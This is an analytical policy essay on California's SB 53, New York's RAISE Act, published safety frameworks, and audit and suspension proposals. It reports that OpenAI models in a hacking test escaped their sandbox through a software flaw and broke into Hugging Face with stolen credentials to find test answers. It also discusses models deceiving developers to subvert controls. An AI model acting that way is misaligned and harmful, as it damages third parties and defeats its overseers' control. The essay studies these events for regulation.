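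The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it applies to. Even a developer just over the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. Smaller frontier developers face no fine under the act, even for breaking the few duties they have, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers. New York's final text also limits fines to large developers.

Incident reports should warn the government early, but three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a developer discovers that a model already on sale could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, this is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt. The developer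 also does not have to withdraw or fix the model, unless its framework commits it to doing so.

Even full and honest disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it. Food labels work because the people who read them also eat the food. Catastrophic risk from AI, however, falls mostly on people who never bought the product, and a customer who wants a good coding assistant has little reason to pay more for one whose developer tests whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Pressure on developers therefore has to come from journalists, employees, courts and legislators.

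### The working group and the July expansion

The working group that Newsom convened after the 2024 veto was led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Its final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The group concluded that publication was not enough and that AI companies' claims also needed independent verification, citing the tobacco companies that had distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence.

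Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the group mostly recommended the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but did not seriously discuss legal liability, which SB 53 also leaves out.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. The bill already protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, when he added the transparency rules on 8 July. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented them as writing into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntarily.

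The July text of SB 53 went further than the law that passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, shows that developers would have had to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, how much access outside testers had before release, and what limits the company had placed on testers discussing their findings. A developer could still have released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but it would have had to publish its reasons for doing so, and few executives would want to sign such an explanation.

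The committee then added a requirement for an annual independent audit. It would not have started until 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its own framework, but not whether the framework was any good.

### What the legislature cut in August and September

The bill came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 29 August without the audit, and legislators rewrote it again by 5 September. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the staff analysis for the Assembly's vote, lists thirteen late changes. The table compares the main provisions before and after those changes.

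| Provision | Before the late changes | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer | Reportable outside tests designed to provoke it | Reportable only if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
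| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarised for the state in confidence |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the advice of the Department of Technology |
| Special whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

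Only the last change made the law stricter. The cuts compound one another, because without an auditor the state depends more on incident reports and whistleblowers, and the same amendments narrowed the provisions for both. Transformer judged that enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify".

Wiener's office told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's staff, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions, but would not say who had asked for which edit. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day. Americans for Responsible Innovation later reminded Congress that Newsom had said the bill "does a little, not enough".

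The newspaper also divided the $1 million fine by 50 deaths to get $20,000 a life. This misdescribes the fine, which punishes breaches of the act, such as failing to follow a framework or report an incident. A developer that did everything the act requires would owe no fine even if its model killed 50 people. The victims' families would have to sue under ordinary law, which the act does not change.

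### Who counts as a whistleblower

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. The September amendments limited the special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The protection for those employees is fairly strong. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to it. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence,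 that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The newspaper concluded that, apart from violations of law, the act mostly protects employees only after someone has died or been injured. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that had supported an early draft, complained that an employee would need "a crystal ball". But the act also protects warnings made before any harm occurs. Its definition of a critical safety incident determines which jobs are covered, not what people in those jobs may report. A biosecurity tester with good grounds to think that an unreleased model could help kill thousands can report this before anyone gets hurt, and need not prove it. Wiener was right when he told the newspaper that he thought the protection "would be before or after" harm.

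The amendments left many people out. A contractor doing the same biosecurity tests has no special protection, and contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. An engineer outside the safety team has only California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. That engineer could safely report that the company had ignored its framework, which breaks the act, but could not safely report a danger that the framework never addressed. A vague framework therefore gives the attorney general less to enforce and most of the staff less that they can safely report. The act does not count a danger likely to kill 30 people as a catastrophic risk, so even the safety team has no special protection for reporting one unless the company has also broken the act.

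Advocates disagreed about the trade. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, found the narrowing "concerning". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended it, saying that protecting too many people would make unfair use of the protection more likely and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. But extending the protection to contractors would not have given them a right to publish anything, because the law protects disclosures to officials and people inside the company, not to newspapers. It also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

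New York has no special whistleblower rules for AI. Employees there rely on the state's general law, which protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law is broader than California's special protection in one respect, because it does not require a danger to more than 50 people.

### New York's bill before the governor rewrote it

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March 2025, resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It banned unreasonably risky releases, required an annual independent audit from the start, and protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. Fines could reach 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, and 15 percent for later violations.

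Legislators amended the RAISE Act on June 3 and June 9, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025), and both houses passed it on June 12. The passed version, which the New York State Senate published under the same title, has no audit or whistleblower section. Cooley's comparison lists both among the provisions that the governor's later amendments removed, but the sponsors had already dropped them.

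The June amendments also replaced the percentage fines with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The maximums stayed the same for a developer that had spent $200 million on computing, but the maximum first fine for one that had spent $2 billion fell from $100 million to $10 million.

The passed bill still required developers to install appropriate safeguards before release, and it let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the release ban. In November, Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the bill as an example of what SB 53 lacked.

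### "Take it or leave it"

In December Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with an almost word-for-word copy of California's law, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had read the draft. One said that SB 53, "always meant to be a floor", would become the ceiling. The large developers already had these duties in California, so a copy would mainly have let a second attorney general punish violations. One of the sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

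The governor had until 20 December to decide. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) recounts that legislators refused her first offer and negotiated some provisions back in. On 19 December she signed the bill as the legislature had passed it, on the understanding that lawmakers would replace it. In the memorandum that DWT quotes, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

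New York calls such a replacement a chapter amendment. Legislators introduced this one on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The table compares the passed bill with the replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

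| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit on release |
| Safeguards | Appropriate ones before release | Those the developer's framework promises |
| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year |
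| Model cards | None | One for each new model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Reportable incidents | Events such as theft of weights or failed controls, if they show an increased risk of critical harm | California's list, mostly limited to events that have caused harm |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
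| Injunctions | Available to the attorney general | Absent from the enforcement clause |
| Redacted parts of the framework | Open to state officials on request, unless federal law forbids it | No right of access |
| Supervising office | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after signing, or 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

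The release ban was the largest loss. If one developer promised never to release a dangerous model without a particular safeguard, another promised to use its judgement, and both then released equally dangerous models without the safeguard, only the first would have broken the final law. Under the bill the legislature passed, a court could have found both in breach.

Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit when applied to the ban, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk and a judge would have had to decide what it meant. The complaint does not explain the other cuts, such as lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, since the two amounts are equally specific.

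New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, the sponsors' best-known victory, matters less than it seems because the final law covers largely the same events as California's. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers an incident, while New York's 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred. The bill the legislature passed would have required a report within 72 hours if a model escaped onto rented servers and ran there for a week without injuring anyone. The final law would require one only if the model had also deceived its developer to subvert controls and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

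Two smaller changes in New York's law may matter more. A California framework describes how the company "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. New York can also fine a company for publishing a framework that does not comply, so one that is too vague could itself be a violation. These provisions set a minimum standard for detail but not for safety.

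The new office can also write rules, which Cooley notes may include further reporting or publication duties. It could perhaps use that power to ask for reports of thefts that have hurt nobody, but it cannot easily use it to restore the release ban. Developers pay for the office, whereas California funds its supervision from the state's general budget.

New York kept one power over release, which depends on filings and fees rather than on whether a model is dangerous. No large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with its addresses, owners and contact details, and paying its share of the office's costs.

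### Anthropic's support for one and doubts about the other

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last round of cuts. It argued that competition could tempt laboratories to scale back their safety work and publish less about it, and that a common legal duty would remove the advantage of doing so. The argument is strongest for developers that already have good frameworks, because the law stops a rival from quietly ignoring its own framework, though not from adopting a weaker one.

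Anthropic also said it wanted later improvements to have developers disclose more about their tests and precautions and to let regulators update the rules. It did not ask for the audit requirement to be restored. The legislature had just simplified the disclosures and taken away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer.

Anthropic was less supportive of RAISE. After the bill passed in June 2025, company co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that Anthropic had taken no official position but was concerned about how broad the bill was. He warned of multi-million-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, which he considered a real risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, called this misleading.

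The bill's text mostly supports Bores. Its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and it scaled fines to the severity of the violation. Clark's point does hold for a start-up that has raised a lot of money but earned little, because the threshold was based on spending rather than revenue. Such a company may have few employees and low sales, but its model can be as dangerous as any other developer's, and the final law exempts it from most of the duties.

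### Accepting disclosure or holding out for more

Advocates who accepted these laws could point to a real legal change. A developer that promises to test its models and then skips the tests now risks a fine, and a second fine if it lies about them. Before 2026, it usually risked little more than embarrassment. The published frameworks may also help victims in court. Transformer suggested that judges and juries could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development, which would restore a little of the liability that SB 53 left out.

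The usual reply is that the laws mostly describe what companies were already doing. Anthropic agreed and gave this as a reason for its support, saying the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Writing existing practice into law can prevent backsliding, which is useful if one expects companies to get worse, but it does much less to address the concerns of people who think existing practice is already too dangerous.

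Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of SB 53's sponsors, defended transparency as "evidence-generating policy". He argued that nobody yet knows exactly which harms will appear, so the state should first collect the information that later rules will need. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but also a reason to object to the September cuts, which will leave later legislators with less of that information. Incident reports will not cover thefts of weights that have hurt nobody, and assessments of internal risks will stay out of public view. The public will receive what remains as anonymised, aggregated summaries, with the first report on incidents due from January 2027.

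The other argument for both laws is that governors would sign them. This is hard to test in California, because the legislature never sent Newsom the July version, which included an audit. The evidence is better in New York, where Hochul was clearly willing to sign a stronger bill than she first offered. After legislators rejected that offer, which had looked final, she agreed to a shorter deadline, a new office and higher fines for repeat offenders. They did not get the release ban, and she might have vetoed the bill if they had insisted on it.

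Andrew Gounardes, who carried the bill in the Senate, called the final version "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it showed that SB 53 was "merely a first step". It went further than SB 53 in some ways, but it lacked the only rule in the bill they had passed in June that could keep a dangerous model off the market.

How much the missing standards matter depends partly on which legislature passes the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step for California and "woefully inadequate" for the country. These judgments are consistent because California passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily amend the law, while Congress may take years to correct a law that everyone agrees is out of date. But California's ability to amend SB 53 helps only if legislators use it, and in November 2025, six weeks after the signing, Wiener said he had no plans to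 update it.

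## What the disclosure laws have produced so far

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so almost everything known about how these laws work comes from SB 53's first eleven months. In that time, a watchdog group has accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework. OpenAI's models have also hacked another company, but the state decided that the law did not cover the incident. The attorney general does not appear to have fined or sued anyone under SB 53.

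### The published frameworks

The leading developers had frameworks before the law required them. *The Conscience Fallacy*, a November 2026 article, cites an April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework published a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic and Meta revised theirs in July and October 2026. xAI updated its framework two days before the law took effect. SB 53 therefore did little to bring about these documents, but it added the risk of a fine for ignoring them.

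SB 53 has not stopped companies from weakening their safety commitments. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found in its latest AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. The law allows this if the developer discloses the change, and it does not cover promises dropped before 2026. Requiring developers to publish changes makes it easier for critics to see when a commitment has been weakened, but it is hard to find evidence that the requirement has prevented this from happening.

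Some companies with frameworks may not have been bound by them at first. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had passed the computing threshold. It expected models from other major laboratories to follow soon. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although CAISI, the US government body that tests advanced models, had found them far easier than similar American models to hijack or trick into ignoring their safeguards.

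### xAI's framework beside the statute

xAI (2025) opens its framework of 30 December 2025 by declaring that it complies with SB 53. The company brought a newer version into effect on 30 June 2026, as xAI (2026) records, so the December text covered the law's first six months. The table sets it beside the ten topics in the statute. The last column considers whether the attorney general could prove that xAI had broken its word.

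| Topic in SB 53 | xAI's text of December 2025 | Could the state prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised standards | Refers to guidance from US and international standards bodies and an industry association, and reviews it every year | Hardly, because xAI does not promise to follow any particular standard |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Two numbers, one for refusals and one for honesty | Yes, for those two numbers |
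| Safeguards | Refusal training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on weapons queries | Yes, if a safeguard were missing |
| Review before release | Looks at test results and safeguards, but benefits may outweigh a bad result | Only if xAI held no review |
| Outside assessors | Cites past outside tests of hacking ability; promises none for future models | No |
| Updating the framework | "Continually", before major new capabilities and after incidents | Perhaps, if a major launch came without an update |
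| Protecting model weights | Enough security to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state | Yes, after such a theft |
| Responding to incidents | Four steps, each of which xAI "may" take | No |
| Internal governance | Staff responsible for each risk, periodic internal audits, anonymous reporting | Yes, if nobody held the role |
| Internal use of models | One sentence promising a review before extensive rollout | Only if xAI held no review |

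xAI's framework lists the stages of making a biological weapon at which the company's filters should block help, from planning an attack to growing pathogens in animal cells. xAI drew up the list with outside specialists. It also gave numbers, which is unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

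xAI's numbers are limits on test scores, however, and neither measures whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which is what the statute asks about. Under the first limit, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This tests whether the model refuses, not what it knows. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, a user who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and xAI does not explain whether its test allows for repeated tries.

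The second limit is a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. This is the framework's only numerical limit for loss of control, a risk whose exact scenarios xAI calls "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". The company also uses several tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking skill, but it set no limits for them and wrote only that it planned to add more thresholds.

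The section on emergencies is weaker still. xAI "may" shut a system down if it determines that leaving it running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. It could therefore reach that conclusion and leave the system running without breaking its framework.

All this probably satisfies SB 53, because the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and a sentence or two is a description. No court has ruled on how much detail that word demands. One omission might count as a violation. The statute also requires developers to explain how they decide when a modified model needs a new transparency report, and xAI's December text doesn't explain this, though one more sentence would have been enough.

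### The first alleged violation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more definite. It sorts models by their capabilities in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in a field must have the safeguards for that level. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

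The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) described the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The dispute concerned safeguards against the model itself going rogue, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

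OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only to a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

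Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, read the same documents and wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI's safety report describes GPT-5.3-Codex as suited to "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This does not prove that the model had long-range autonomy, because a person can supervise a long task, but it makes the indirect tests that OpenAI chose and ran more important.

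The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the published documents, because the answer depends on the meaning of an unclear sentence and on how a model behaved in private tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists.

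Publication let the Midas Project compare OpenAI's promise with its release, and OpenAI had to state publicly that it was "confident in our compliance". But the case gives other developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. xAI's December text had no threshold for hacking ability and relied on the model's basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks. Had xAI released the same model under that text, the Midas Project could not have made this accusation. OpenAI was open to it because it had set a threshold and chose the cautious label when the evidence was unclear. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little, and noted that a company may change its plan as needed. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the relevant passage.

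### The hack that the law did not cover

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, detected an intruder that had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in a few hours. Hugging Face shut the attack down on its own. Days later OpenAI linked the attack to its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

According to KQED, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service for fetching software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using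 stolen credentials, among other methods.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The state said SB 53 did not require the company to report the hack, according to Pho's (2026) Mission Local article, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply, because there were no reports of deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

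It is less clear whether the hack fits the fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke this deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox. A lawyer could therefore argue that the hack was reportable, but would have to show that exploiting a software flaw amounts to deceiving the developer, which is doubtful. New York's bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would probably have covered the hack even without deception, because it counted a failure of controls that increased the risk of critical harm.

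Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that Newsom should have chosen the original bill, SB 1047.

In August OpenAI itself asked for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers must monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another company's security. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and cited an expert who thought the request might also hinder competitors. Even if so, the proposal addresses a real gap, and OpenAI was in a good position to describe it because it had just suffered such a failure.

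KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had broken out of containment. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others may have had no such incidents, or may have chosen not to mention them. Because disclosure was voluntary, counting the reported incidents makes companies that disclose more look more dangerous.

Outsiders cannot yet use the state's own records to correct this. The emergency services office, Cal OES, receives the reports, and its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal and gives no count of submissions. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders must wait for the state's first summary in 2027. Developers' summaries of internal-use risks are also confidential, and a developer may submit them on another "reasonable schedule" instead of quarterly.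 Brookings expected these summaries, together with incident reports and yearly framework updates, to create "a continuous feedback loop", but the public cannot see whether that loop exists.

### What the record can and cannot show

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework and whether it mentions the ten topics. Sometimes, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders can also check whether the developer seems to have followed its framework. These checks don't show whether a catastrophe has become less likely.

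Even a longer record without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the law works. Suppose the law cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of a year without one would rise only from 98 percent to 99 percent. It would take about 108 years without a catastrophe before that record was three times as likely with the law's effect as without it.

Near misses are more informative because they happen more often. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a press release from the Governor of California dated 18 November 2026, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If every developer had to report such escapes, a fall from 40 a year to 20 would show up fairly quickly. Better engineering, rather than the law, might have caused the fall,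 but officials would at least know that something had improved. SB 53 does not cover most near misses, so it collects little of the evidence that could show whether it works.

### Two reports on the state laws

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve colleagues offer guidance to the people who must implement SB 53 and similar laws. They first explain the reasoning behind SB 53, then discuss the trade-offs in implementing each of its components. They begin with what they call an "evidence dilemma," in which a government that regulates early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know and letting government check it.

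SB 53 is in its eleventh month, and the report lists several basic choices that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and recommends that the state get better at evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends preparing for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI.

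Their description of the law as "trust but verify" is generous, because the statute provides for no inspections or audits. The phrase better fits the working group's 2025 recommendations. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led that working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. They know the law unusually well, but some of them are assessing an approach they helped design or administer.

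In October, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, published a report by John Bailey comparing the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bailey concludes that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point", because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow (AEI). Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that disclosure "leaves space for experimentation" where rigid technical requirements would not.

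SB 53 lets OpenAI set a threshold for hacking ability and xAI set none, but it does not require either company to publish enough for outsiders to tell which approach worked better. The case for flexibility would be stronger if the law required developers to report escapes and near misses in a common form, so that outsiders could compare results while developers still chose their own precautions.

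### Why California cannot ask for more

The state could have objected that xAI's framework was too thin only if the framework broke the statute, because SB 53 gives no agency the power to write rules about what a framework must contain. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". Officials could publish nonbinding guidance. The attorney general could also sue over a vague passage and ask a judge what "approaches" means, but a lawsuit could take years and settle only one point.

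An agency with rulemaking power could require every framework to set a capability threshold for each kind of catastrophe in the law, name the safeguards that apply above it, and state what the company will do in an emergency. Under such a rule, xAI would have had to add thresholds for hacking and loss of control, and to commit to an emergency response instead of listing possible ones. The rule would also remove much of the advantage of being vague, since a developer that sets a clear threshold currently risks an accusation that a vaguer rival avoids.

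An agency could also react sooner than the legislature. California bills ordinarily take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators agree that the matter is urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 to make escapes like the July hack reportable would take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the hack. An agency with the power to define incidents would also need time to write a regulation, but it could have started the month of the hack.

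Bailey's point about the speed of AI is a good reason not to fix detailed tests in a statute, but a weaker reason not to let an agency revise them. A stronger objection to agency rules is that the agency may choose badly. If it had required every developer to use a particular biology test in 2025, companies might still be reporting scores on it after it had become too easy for newer models. An agency could also adopt a weak industry template and give it official approval. Rulemaking power is more useful if the agency has technical staff and the law stops it from lowering the standard.

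Even with rulemaking power under a disclosure law, an agency could not ban dangerous releases, and Moses points out that no California law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. The resulting report, which he released in November, proposes that the state set baseline standards instead of the companies. It also calls for wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to shut models down. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will have to decide whether to pursue these proposals.

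New York will be the first test of rulemaking under a disclosure law. If xAI or another developer publishes a framework there whose emergency plan lists only steps the company "may" take, the state's new office will have to decide whether the plan is detailed enough.

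## Outside audits and the power to stop a model

New York's officials will judge a framework mostly by reading it. An auditor can also question the company's staff and check its records against what it has published. Illinois's SB 315 and the main federal drafts of 2026 require audits. But an audit that uncovers a serious danger achieves little if nobody can make the company fix or withdraw the model, so some federal drafts combine audits with a power to suspend models.

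### How an audit would work under the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, a large developer's annual auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, including those for models it used only internally.

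The developer would choose both its annual auditor and its verifiers. It could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the audit's result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write them.

Both the annual auditor and the verifier would get access to the records, staff, systems and unredacted documents they reasonably needed. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, and could limit note-taking and copying. The developer's security rules for a verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored". The verifier would have to report any material limit on its access, so officials would at least learn if a company had refused to show its test logs.

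The annual auditor would report to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is inconsistent about how much of this report officials would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could ask for the full text of its report and the evidence behind it.

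Suppose a verifier reports on 1 March that a model's filters on weapons questions fail too often, and recommends new filters before the next release. The developer has until 15 March to describe what it will do. It says it will release the next model first and replace the filters later. The verifier has another week to give a signed opinion, and writes that this plan is inadequate. By 31 March the Under Secretary has that opinion too.

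The bill does not clearly require anything further. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting what it had done, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, so it may refer only to a verifier's failings.

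In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, found the same gap in the draft Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act's predecessor. He noted that the government could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but perhaps not for ignoring what the auditor found. The regulator might try to fill the gap by writing a rule, but Bullock preferred a clear penalty in the law itself, because courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into general wording.

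The Under Secretary could still respond to the report of 1 March by ordering an extra assessment or by raising the minimum requirements for every developer's framework, although a new regulation takes months. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report, and victims of a later disaster could use the ignored warning in court.

The verifier would judge the developer against a standard that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Precautions meet it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model were expected to produce $300 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $10 trillion disaster, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would pass, even if a cheap safeguard could halve the danger. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, which gives the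 developer a strong incentive to estimate its usefulness generously.

The bill does not require a verifier's approval before release, so the developer would make the first judgement. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to leaving this judgement to companies that have "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems".

### Why a paid auditor may be lenient

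Illinois lets developers hire and pay their auditors. According to Bullock, SB 315 requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but gives no state body explicit power to define those phrases. He expected auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He argued that only the uncertain prospect of lawsuits after a disaster would discourage companies from hiring an auditor who would approve anything. He thought the provisions were well designed and blamed these problems on the state's limited capacity to run a complex technical programme.

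The generally accepted standards may not exist either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its audits and other main requirements depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. Without agreed methods, it is hard to prove that an auditor was too lenient. If a financial auditor lets a company count the same sale twice, another accountant can show the mistake, but an AI auditor who accepts a weak test of biological risk can reply that experts have not agreed on a better one.

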